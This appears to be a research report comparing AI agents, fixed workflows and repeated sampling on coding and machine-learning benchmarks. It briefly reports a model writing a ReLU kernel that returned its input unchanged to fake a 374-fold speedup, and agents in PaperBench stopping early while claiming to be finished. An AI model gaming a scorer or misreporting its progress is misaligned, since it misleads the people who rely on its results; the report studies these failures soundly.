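Search programs like AlphaEvolve need only a model that answers prompts. Letting a model act over many steps takes more resources, so it is worthwhile only if the model gets much further that way than by answering once. A search program can also give the model feedback, so evidence that feedback helps doesn't by itself show that agents are needed.

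### How errors add up

Suppose that a task takes n steps, that each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and that one wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success is then

P(success) = p^n

and the length of task that succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At p = 0.999, it has the same chance of completing about 693. This improvement raises the score on a test of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

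Now add a checker that catches 90% of wrong steps, never rejects a correct one and allows one retry, which has the same 99% chance as the first attempt. Out of 10,000 steps, 100 go wrong at first. The checker misses 10 of these and catches 90, and the retry fixes about 89 of the 90. About 11 errors are left, so the reliability of a step rises to

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.99891

and the length rises from 69 steps to about 636. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

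| Checker, with p = 0.99 | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| Catches 50% of errors, one retry | 137 |
| Catches 90% of errors, one retry | 636 |
| Catches 90% of errors, unlimited retries | 687 |
| Catches 90% of errors, but the one retry works only half the time | 126 |

Unlimited retries add little because nearly all the remaining errors are ones the checker missed. The last row is probably the most realistic for research, since a misunderstanding that caused the first error will often cause it again. Running the code is a good check for crashes, but a baseline trained with the wrong batch size runs without any error message.

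This arithmetic is a reason to use feedback, which a fixed workflow can also provide with a checker and a retry. It favours agents over such a workflow only if they find errors that the programmer didn't plan for.

### Reliability over a long run

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether reliability stays constant. Their prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

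All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B. The accuracy of individual steps also fell as the run went on, which the formula above doesn't allow for.

To find out why, the team edited the record of the model's earlier answers. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. The more wrong answers the team inserted, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". They suggest it happens because language models learn to produce a likely continuation of a text, and the likely continuation of a list of mistakes is another mistake. Length had little effect on models with more than 200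 billion parameters, but their own earlier errors still made them less accurate.

Switching on reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were then about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. For models that didn't reason, deleting the earlier answers from the prompt also helped, but telling them to check their own work helped only partly.

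Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps within one answer. The team measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% success. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed beyond about six. Among reasoning models, all from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If all of GPT-5's steps were equally reliable, it would have made about one error in 10,000 steps. A sum is an easy case because the model can work out parts of it separately. Still, a single answer can evidently contain thousands of reliable steps when none of them depends on the result of an experiment.

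### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the arithmetic of compounding errors to METR's data on agents. He measured length by how long a task takes people, as METR does, instead of by counting steps. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

where T is its 50% time horizon. T is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes a day's work half the time finishes two days' work a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon is about a third of T, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord thought this pattern would arise if long tasks were chains of subtasks and agents rarely recovered from failing one. His curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's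 own, which has an extra parameter.

The model turned out to be too simple. A later version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons, not a third. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis that let the failure rate change during a task:

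S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in the original model. When k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The fitted values were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which imply these success rates:

| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| A quarter of it | 84% | 74% | 66% |
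| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

So agents would do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. Ord warns that estimates of very high reliability are deeply uncertain. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the new curve can't establish whether agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task. They might, if getting through the early part means they have understood the problem, but a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks. It completes 81%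 of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones, or 41% overall, where the half-life model predicts 25%. The failure rate appears to fall with length even though it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within a task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate falls as the task goes on, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first, so it is more likely to succeed once at the two-hour task than twice at the one-hour task.

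Zhao made this comparison with METR's published runs and found no evidence that failure rates fall. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the rate appeared to rise. In the newer release, the evidence of a rise disappeared when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. A rise could also mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. The preprint relies on assumptions the data can't verify, such as that runs are independent, and AI tools did much of the derivation and drafting. The analysis does make clear that METR's curve can't show whether agents recover from their mistakes over a long project.

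### Many answers instead of many steps

A model that can't act can still answer the same question many times. If each answer is right with probability q, and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 5%, ten answers give a 40% chance and a hundred give 99%.

Real gains are smaller because problems differ in difficulty. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested an open model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs from real software projects. It fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt. If every bug had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed, five attempts would have fixed 58%. Five attempts actually fixed 30%, and 250 attempts fixed 56%. For many of the remaining bugs, the chance of success per attempt was probably close to zero, so repetition helps little. Each attempt was itself a run of many steps in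 a scaffold, so sampling can supplement acting as well as replace it.

A correct answer is useful only if something can identify it. Software projects have tests that can check a repair, but many mathematics problems have no such check. Brown and colleagues had a small model answer mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 answers, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they used majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) to pick one answer per problem, the share of problems answered correctly rose by at most 0.9 percentage points over the same range, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

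Repeated sampling with an automatic scorer is the simplest kind of search program. The scorer has to be sound, because the program keeps whatever scores best, even if it is a mistake. *JustGoal* (2026) cites a test of kernels for graphics chips (GPUs) in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to write one for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input sizes used in the test, its kernel returned the input unchanged and appeared to run 374 times as fast as the original. A program choosing the fastest of a thousand kernels would very likely have chosen that one.

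### What feedback adds

GPU kernels are convenient for comparing one answer, many answers and feedback, because a computer can check them. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 250 tasks at three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations, and whole networks. A model had to write a kernel that gave correct results and ran faster than the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks.

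The table shows the percentage of tasks on which two DeepSeek models succeeded. R1 is a reasoning model and V3 is not. Every method except the single attempt used ten calls to the model. The team could not test repeated sampling with R1.

| Method | V3: operations | V3: sequences | V3: networks | R1: operations | R1: sequences | R1: networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 6 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 36 | 2 |
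| Ten separate samples | 11 | 14 | 14 | – | – | – |
| Revision, seeing only its last kernel | 9 | 7 | 14 | 18 | 44 | 4 |
| Revision with errors and test results | 13 | 5 | 22 | 41 | 62 | 12 |
| Revision with timing measurements as well | 19 | 6 | 14 | 43 | 72 | 18 |

R1's score on sequences of operations rose from 36% to 72%. Revising its own code without seeing any results accounted for 8 points of that gain, and feedback from running the code accounted for the other 28. V3 gained much less from the same feedback. On sequences, it did better with ten separate samples than with any kind of revision, so the value of feedback depends on whether the model can use it. But even with 100 attempts at each task, V3 failed to write a single correct kernel for a group of 34 convolution tasks.

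This is evidence that feedback helps, but not that agents are needed. Ouyang and colleagues used a fixed workflow in which a program ran each kernel and returned the results, and the model could only write the next version.

Feedback also helps with some faults more than others. Within ten rounds, R1 produced a correct kernel for more than 90% of the tasks at the first two levels, though not always a faster one. Most of the kernels that were still wrong ran without crashing but gave wrong numbers, perhaps because a failed comparison gives the model less information than a compiler error does. *KernelBenchX* (2026), a later test with 176 tasks, similarly found that rounds of revision mostly repaired code that would not compile, and did much less to make results correct or kernels fast. If this holds for research more widely, feedback from acting will help most with bugs that cause visible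 failures, and least with experiments that run smoothly but measure the wrong thing.

A more recent study, *NKI-Agent* (2026), tested Claude Opus 4.8 on kernels for Amazon's AI chips, which are written in a language with little training data. The model either answered once or worked with tools that included compiler feedback. On a set of 60 tasks, its success rate was 0% with one answer and 63.3% with tools. On the full set of 150, it was 6% with one answer and 77.3% with tools.

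Having more turns does not by itself explain the gain, because in one configuration without tools, five turns scored the same 15% as a single answer. Fine-tuning the study's base model on kernel code added 5 percentage points and giving it tools added 6.7, but doing both added 15, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from each.

Such a large gap is probably typical of unfamiliar languages, where even a strong model has to discover the compiler's rules by trial and error. The gap should be smaller for ordinary Python code, which models know well. The comparison also shows how much tools add to a single answer, but it doesn't separate the effect of the feedback they supply from the effect of letting the model choose how to use it. Separating them requires comparing an agent with a fixed workflow that can also run its code.

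### Fixed steps against free choice

*Agentless* (2024) describes a system that repairs software bugs with a fixed workflow of three phases: find the code at fault, write a repair, and check it. The system did not let the model choose its next step or use complex tools. It fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at a cost of about $0.70 each. That was the best result among open-source systems at the time, including far more complicated agents. OpenAI adopted the workflow to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

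Its lead applied only to open-source systems. Brown and colleagues, also in 2024, cited 43% as the best single-attempt result, from a system that combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's question was whether complex agents were worthwhile given the limited abilities of models at the time, and AI companies have since trained their models heavily for tool use. The result is good evidence that agents were not the best way to fix bugs with 2024 models, but much weaker evidence about later ones.

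A year later, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, tried the same approach on research code. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses the code behind four published machine-learning papers, with one or more important functions deleted. The AI system has to read the paper, write the missing functions, run the experiments and report results within 5% of the originals. An agent could search the files, edit them and run commands in any order, for up to 50 steps. A fixed workflow retrieved relevant text and code, filled in the missing function and ran the experiment.

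| Model | Fixed workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 35.3% |
| o3-mini | 27.8% | 33.3% |

Running GPT-4o as an agent instead of in a workflow quadrupled its score. For o3-mini, a reasoning model, the gap was only 5.5 percentage points. The o3-mini percentages are consistent with a sample of 36 tasks, in which case the agent solved two more tasks than the workflow. The study therefore gives strong evidence that GPT-4o needed to act, but weak evidence that o3-mini did.

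Debugging probably explains part of the agents' advantage. About 69% of the agents' first attempts crashed, close to the 67% for o3-mini in the fixed workflow, but the agents could read the error and try again. In 29% of runs, they fixed a crash and got the code to run, and in 19% of runs the code was also correct.

More reasoning made up for some of this shortfall. Without reasoning, o3-mini scored 8.3% in the fixed workflow, the same as GPT-4o. With more reasoning, its score rose to 27.8% and then levelled off, while an agent allowed more interactions reached about 39%. A model that reasons longer before it writes can avoid some of the errors an agent would have to discover, but apparently not all.

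Kim and colleagues also compared one attempt with five. Using the correct answers to choose the best of five runs raised GPT-4o's score from 35.3% to 48.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31.8% to 42.2%. When the model had to choose for itself, it achieved only part of that gain. The agents also did worse on larger tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 36.5% of tasks with one function missing but only 9.6% with two. If success on each function were independent, the rate for two would be about 13%, so errors compounded slightly faster than the simple formula predicts. With five functions missing, most models almost never succeeded.

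Fixed workflows were still competitive with agents on some tasks in 2026. *PTXBench* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on five GPU workloads in two setups. In the fixed workflow, a program returned the results of each attempt to the model and prompted it for a revision. In the other setup, the model ran in Antigravity, a coding agent that could edit files and decide when to test its code. Both could request eight evaluations per run. The fixed workflow had the better median result on all four workloads that involved attention, a central operation in language models, while the agent did better on matrix multiplication. The agent used 3.3 to 5.1 times as many tokens as the fixed workflow.

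Each arrangement had only four runs per workload, so the exact margins mean little, but the result suggests that a capable model doesn't always do better when it chooses its own steps. Improving a kernel mostly means writing, testing and revising code, and a programmer can set that order in advance. Rebuilding an experiment from a paper leaves more for the model to decide, because it has to search through unfamiliar code and work out why a run crashed. Choosing a hypothesis or noticing that an experiment addresses the wrong question would leave it even more to decide, but these tests gave every system its problem and its measure of success.

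## The same model in different scaffolds

Running one model in several scaffolds is the most direct test of the claim that the scaffold, not the model, is now the bottleneck to automation.

### Machine-learning competitions

On the website Kaggle, people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past competitions into a test for AI systems. A system has 24 hours to train a model and submit its predictions. It wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the original leaderboard, where bronze required a finish in the top 10% in the largest competitions and the top 40% in small ones.

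Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Valid submissions | Medals |
|---|---|---|
| MLAB | 44.3% | 0.8% |
| OpenHands | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| AIDE | 54.9% | 8.7% |

The medal rate varied about tenfold between scaffolds, although the shares of valid submissions were fairly close. Part of the reason is that in MLAB and OpenHands the model could end its own run, and it sometimes did so within minutes. AIDE kept prompting it for improvements until the 24 hours were over or there were 500 candidate solutions. In MLAB, the model also tended to open files thousands of lines long, which filled its context.

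AIDE is closer to a search program than to an agent, as this report uses those terms. Its code decides which earlier solution to work on and whether to request a repair or an improvement, and the model writes the new version. MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose agents that let the model choose which tools to use. The result shows that scaffolds mattered a great deal in 2024, but AIDE, the best of the three, gave the model less freedom than the other two, much as Agentless did for software bugs.

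Changing the model also had a large effect. In AIDE, OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions, nearly twice GPT-4o's rate. GPT-4o reached 17.0% when it had six attempts at each competition and a medal in any attempt counted.

### Search strategy or editing operations

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, took AIDE apart to find out which piece limited it. They separated its search policy, which picks the earlier solution to work on, from its operators, which are the ways it can produce a new one. AIDE's policy is greedy, so apart from repairing broken code it always works on the solution with the best validation score. It has four operators:

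- Draft: write a new solution from scratch.
- Debug: repair a solution, given its error message.
- Improve: make exactly one measurable change to a working solution.
- Memory: add a summary of earlier designs and their scores to the prompt.

The team tried two more elaborate policies, evolutionary search and Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between promising solutions and ones it has rarely explored. They found that AIDE's operators were the bottleneck, so a better policy could help only once the operators improved.

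The new operators prompt the model for simple solutions at first and more complex ones after several attempts. When the model is improving a solution, the only other attempts in its prompt are those that started from the same place, which encourages it to try something different. When it is debugging, the prompt includes the whole chain of failed repairs, so the model is less likely to undo a fix and then redo it. The prompts also encourage longer reasoning. With these operators and a better search policy, the medal rate on 22 of the easier competitions rose from 39.6% to 47.7%. But the new operators also roughly doubled the amount of text the model produced, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

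Moving AIDE into the team's own computing environment raised its medal rate by 10.68 percentage points over the published figure, more than the 8.1 points gained from the new operators and search policy. The new environment had a much more powerful processor, which might explain part of the increase. But Chan and colleagues had found that GPT-4o in AIDE did about equally well with zero, one or two graphics processors, so hardware was not obviously the reason.

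Toledo and colleagues also measured how much the systems lost by choosing the wrong final solution. The systems choose by validation score, but the solution with the best validation score is often not the best on the hidden test data. Choosing by the hidden test score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. No scaffold can use that score, but more careful validation might recover some of the loss.

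### Replicating papers

In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a model had to replicate a recent machine-learning paper without the original code, a task much closer to research. The benchmark covers 20 papers. Rubrics written with the papers' authors divide the work into 8,316 criteria, which an AI judge checks.

The team's main scaffold, BasicAgent, ran the model in a loop with tools and let it decide when to stop. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had run into a problem it couldn't solve. A second scaffold, IterativeAgent, removed the option to stop and told the model to work in small steps.

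| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

Which of the two scaffolds is better depends on the model. IterativeAgent nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude's by almost a quarter, which put o1 ahead. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have come out ahead again if they had removed the option to stop without changing the prompts.

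IterativeAgent kept o1 from stopping early, but o1 then ran into other limits. Extending its time from 12 hours to 36 raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. The team observed that models could write sensible multi-step plans but failed to carry them out. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours (counting the best of three attempts at each paper), while o1 scored 26.6%. A later system shows a similar plateau at a much higher level. *AIRA_2* (2026), the successor to Toledo and colleagues' work, reports an average percentile rank of 81.5% on Kaggle competitions after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72.

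### Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data from a paper in computer science, social science or medicine, and has to run the code and answer questions about the results. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard team had run many models on it in a standard scaffold called CORE-Agent. In late 2025, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in CORE-Agent. The team checked his result and published it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

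| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The team later raised the 78% to 95% after correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing one that nobody can run any more. The 42% comes from the original grading, so it should be compared with the 78%.

Greater spending doesn't seem to explain the difference. According to the leaderboard's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*, the run in CORE-Agent cost about $169 and the run in Claude Code about $87. In a third scaffold, designed for many kinds of task, Opus 4.5 scored 33% and the run cost $127. These figures don't account for the discounts companies give for repeated text, which could change the comparison somewhat.

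Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, but in Claude Code it scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.1. Testing every model in one scaffold can hide progress if newer models work differently, even though it seems like the fair way to compare them.

The leaderboard team was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. A METR experiment from early 2026 is some evidence that Opus 4.5 doesn't need Claude Code. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, on its time-horizon tasks. Neither product gave a significantly longer time horizon than METR's own scaffolds. Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but little or no better than in METR's scaffolds, which suggests that much of the CORE-Bench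 gap came from a poor match between CORE-Agent and the new model.

### Choosing training data

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on choosing training data, a routine task in AI development. An agent had to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000. A fixed program then used them to fine-tune a model that answers questions about images, and scored the model on eight benchmarks. The agent saw the scores and could revise its choice over ten rounds.

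Kang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code under five sets of instructions. They also had a model label each round as a new type of strategy or a shallow adjustment, such as taking a few more examples from a source that had helped before.

| Instructions | Mean score | Range | Rounds with a new type of strategy | Shallow rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 33.7 | 32.5–34.0 | 27% | 47% |
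| A list of possible strategies | 33.8 | 33.7–34.0 | 43% | 46% |
| Optional notes on published methods | 33.6 | 33.4–33.7 | 38% | 37% |
| Must cite evidence for every change | 32.9 | 32.5–33.3 | 34% | 9% |
| Must adapt a published method every round | 34.0 | 32.6–34.9 | 67% | 0% |

For comparison, the image model scored 28.8 without fine-tuning, 31.9 on average when fine-tuned on 10,000 random examples, and 37.1 when fine-tuned on the whole pool. The agent therefore beat random selection in every condition, and changing its instructions moved the mean score by at most 1.1 points.

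The instructions changed what the agent did much more than they changed its typical result. Requiring it to adapt a published method eliminated shallow rounds, but its mean score rose by only 0.3 points, well within the variation between sessions (a standard deviation of 0.8). Requiring it to cite evidence also led to work that the study labeled more careful, but the mean score fell.

The best single result is more favourable to the scaffold. That run scored 34.9, higher than two published selection methods that used ten times as much data. The agent selected examples on which the model made large errors, then dropped those with the largest errors because they were probably faulty. When given only the task, it never came up with this kind of strategy. A developer who can run several sessions and keep the best might care more about this result than about the mean. But it is only one run, and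 Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of the several parts of their stricter instructions helped.

### Minimal scaffolds and research judgement

Kaggle competitions and data selection both have an automatic scorer. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents 82 tasks about less formal parts of research. In some, the agent has to judge whether data is valid given the state of the field, or recognise that a research direction is a dead end. The team looked for tasks that people find easy and agents often get wrong.

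Claude Opus 4.7 completed 68.3% of the tasks when it ran in mini-SWE-agent, 64.6% in Hermes Agent and 62.2% in Claude Code. Mini-SWE-agent is a very small open-source scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. Wang and colleagues conclude that research agents don't need complex scaffolding and that the model's reasoning is the main bottleneck.

The study suggests that the choice among these three scaffolds matters little. No model's success rate varied by more than about 6 points between scaffolds, while the success rates of the six models in Claude Code ranged from 51.3% to 62.2%. The best scaffold beat the worst by only about five tasks, so the study doesn't establish that the simplest one is better.

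Purpose-built research systems can also be hard to rank. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares seven of them, including AIDE and Karpathy's autoresearch, on 18 machine-learning tasks. The margins between the leading systems were small relative to the variation between random seeds.

### Puzzle games

The most striking gap between scaffolds in 2026 comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on visual puzzle games rather than research. Players have to work out the rules of each game. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models.

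Context management plausibly has a large effect in a long game and in a research project that runs for days. But a game gives clear and frequent feedback about progress, which research often lacks, so we shouldn't expect a 37-point gain to carry over to research.

Rodionov examined what a scaffold can add on the same benchmark by comparing four versions of an agent based on Codex. The baseline was a general agent with tools and a workspace. The second version changed one instruction so that the agent stopped and reported whenever it was unsure. An automatic controller then restated the goal and prompted it to continue, without giving advice. The third version also moved the decision to restart a lost game from the model to a script. The last was a specialised agent that organised its records by level and attempt and had to maintain a written description of the game.

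| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | Scripted restarts | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The specialised agent had no extra information about the rules of the games. The general agent could have organised its files in the same way, and its prompt already explained when to restart, but it evidently did not follow that instruction every time. Moving the restart decision into a script closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap between the second version and the specialised agent. In the learning-rate test, a script that blocked comparisons between runs with different batch sizes would be more reliable than an instruction to check the batch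 sizes.

The better scores also cost more. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised agent's token cost, by Rodionov's measure, was almost seven times the baseline's. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the ratio was about 1.7. The stop-and-report instruction also didn't help everywhere. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, it changed scores by between −1.5 and +2.3 points.

### Mini-SWE-agent and the trouble with SWE-bench

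If a scaffold mostly makes up for a model's weaknesses, a minimal scaffold should do better with each new model. Mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python, fits this prediction. Its developers reported that with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, it fixed about 65% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. They later reported more than 74% with stronger models. In 2024, teams needed much more elaborate scaffolds to reach far lower scores.

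SWE-bench Verified has serious faults, though. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the whole set, so scores much above 80% are hard to interpret. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that has memorized a fix needs little help from a scaffold, so contamination could make simple scaffolds look better than they are. The general trend for mini-SWE-agent is probably real, because the gains are large, but differences of a few points between scaffolds near the top mean very little.

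### Scaffolds that AI systems design

People wrote all the scaffolds described so far, but a coding agent can also edit its own. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent. A model reads the record of the agent's failures and proposes a change to the agent's code, and the system tests the new version on software problems. The system keeps an archive of working versions and can start the next change from any of them, so a weak version may still lead to a good one.

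The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, but after 80 rounds the score on a part of SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts at a repair before choosing one.

The score more than doubled with no change to the model, but this is weaker evidence for the bottleneck claim than it first appears, because the starting scaffold was poor. Anthropic had already reported 49% on SWE-bench Verified for the same model in a simple scaffold its engineers wrote. The automated search therefore seems to have caught up with competent human design, which is useful but doesn't show that the model had much more unused ability. Making several attempts also uses more computation.

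In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that methods guided mainly by scores are wasteful, because a score doesn't show why an agent failed and reliable scores are expensive. They cite an earlier method in which designing one agent cost about $500, with only 20 sample tasks. Their own method uses an optimising agent that reads the full record of each run, looks for why it succeeded or failed, and proposes a change to the task agent's instructions, procedure, tools or memory. It then compares the proposals from many tasks and keeps the changes that seem useful across the whole field.

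Two examples from ReCreate show the kinds of problems such a system finds. Agents doing data analysis often judged a model by its accuracy on the data it had trained on. The language model could hold out separate data for testing, but it did so reliably only when the scaffold required it. On software tasks, agents often saved their changes in a way that left the grader with an empty patch. Adding one check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2%. Across 13 test settings, ReCreate consistently did better than scaffolds written by people. The main results use GPT-5-mini, a small model, which may benefit more from this help than a leading model would.

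### Five scaffolds or five attempts

Hao and colleagues also report that 184 software bugs were fixed by at least one of five scaffolds, while the best single scaffold fixed 147. This difference seems to support the bottleneck claim directly, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model could fix the other 37 bugs and the best scaffold prevented it from doing so.

But agents are partly random, so one scaffold will fix somewhat different bugs each time it runs. Five runs of a single scaffold would therefore also fix more bugs between them than any one run. The formula for repeated sampling, 1 − (1 − q)^k, applies to each bug separately, where q is now the chance that one run fixes it.

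Suppose that the best scaffold always fixes 120 bugs and has a 30% chance of fixing each of 90 others. One run fixes 120 + 27 = 147 on average. Five runs would fix about 83% of the uncertain bugs, for a total of 195, which is more than the five different scaffolds fixed together. Now suppose that it always fixes 135 bugs and has a 20% chance of fixing each of 60 others. The average for one run is still 147, but five runs fix only about 175. That is nine fewer than the five different scaffolds fixed together, and only those nine would have to be explained by a difference between scaffolds.

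Both sets of numbers are invented, but neither is extreme. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, six attempts in the same scaffold nearly doubled GPT-4o's medal rate, and in Brown and colleagues' repeated-sampling study, five attempts nearly doubled the number of repaired bugs. The rise from 147 to 184 is only 25%. Both experiments started from much lower success rates, which left more room for improvement, so we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect here. But they make chance a serious explanation for most or all of the difference.

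The obvious control is to run the best scaffold five times and count the bugs it fixes at least once. If the total were 165, repetition alone could account for 18 of the 37 extra bugs, and about 19 would need another explanation. To test whether particular scaffolds suit particular bugs, researchers could run every scaffold twice, using the first runs to choose a scaffold for each bug and the second runs to check whether those choices fix more bugs than the best single scaffold.

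Even a real difference of this kind would help only where reliable tests can pick out the correct repair from the five.

### Whether stronger models need less help

In *MARS* (2026), a scaffold's advantage on MLE-bench changed from one model to the next. The paper tested two generations of Google's Gemini in AIDE and in AIRA-dojo, the system that Toledo and colleagues built.

| Model | Medals in AIDE | Medals in AIRA-dojo | Valid submissions in AIDE | Valid submissions in AIRA-dojo |
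|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.6% | 20.0% | 68.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.8% | 31.1% | 55.6% | 97.8% |

With the newer model, the gap in medals between AIRA-dojo and AIDE grew from 4 percentage points to 13. The newer model produced valid submissions almost every time in AIRA-dojo, but in AIDE it did so less often than its predecessor, so much of the improvement was lost in the older scaffold. If each row covers 45 runs, which would fit the percentages, the gap grew from two medals to six, and chance could account for some of that. Claude Code's advantage on CORE-Bench was also largest with the newest model.

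Rodionov's results seem to go the other way. The specialised agent's lead over the baseline was 25.6 points with the weakest configuration and 8.3 with the strongest. But the strongest baseline was already at 89.6%, so no scaffold could have gained more than 10.4. Measured as a share of the baseline's shortfall from a perfect score, the benefit rose:

| Model and reasoning effort | Lead of the specialised agent | Share of the shortfall removed |
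|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 25.6 points | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 20.7 points | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 21.4 points | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 8.3 points | 79% |

With stronger models, some scaffold aids become unnecessary, as the success of mini-SWE-agent indicates, but a stronger model can also lose more performance when its scaffold doesn't suit it. The evidence therefore doesn't show a steady decline in how much scaffolds matter. This is roughly what the Anthropic engineer who built the three-agent scaffold expected.

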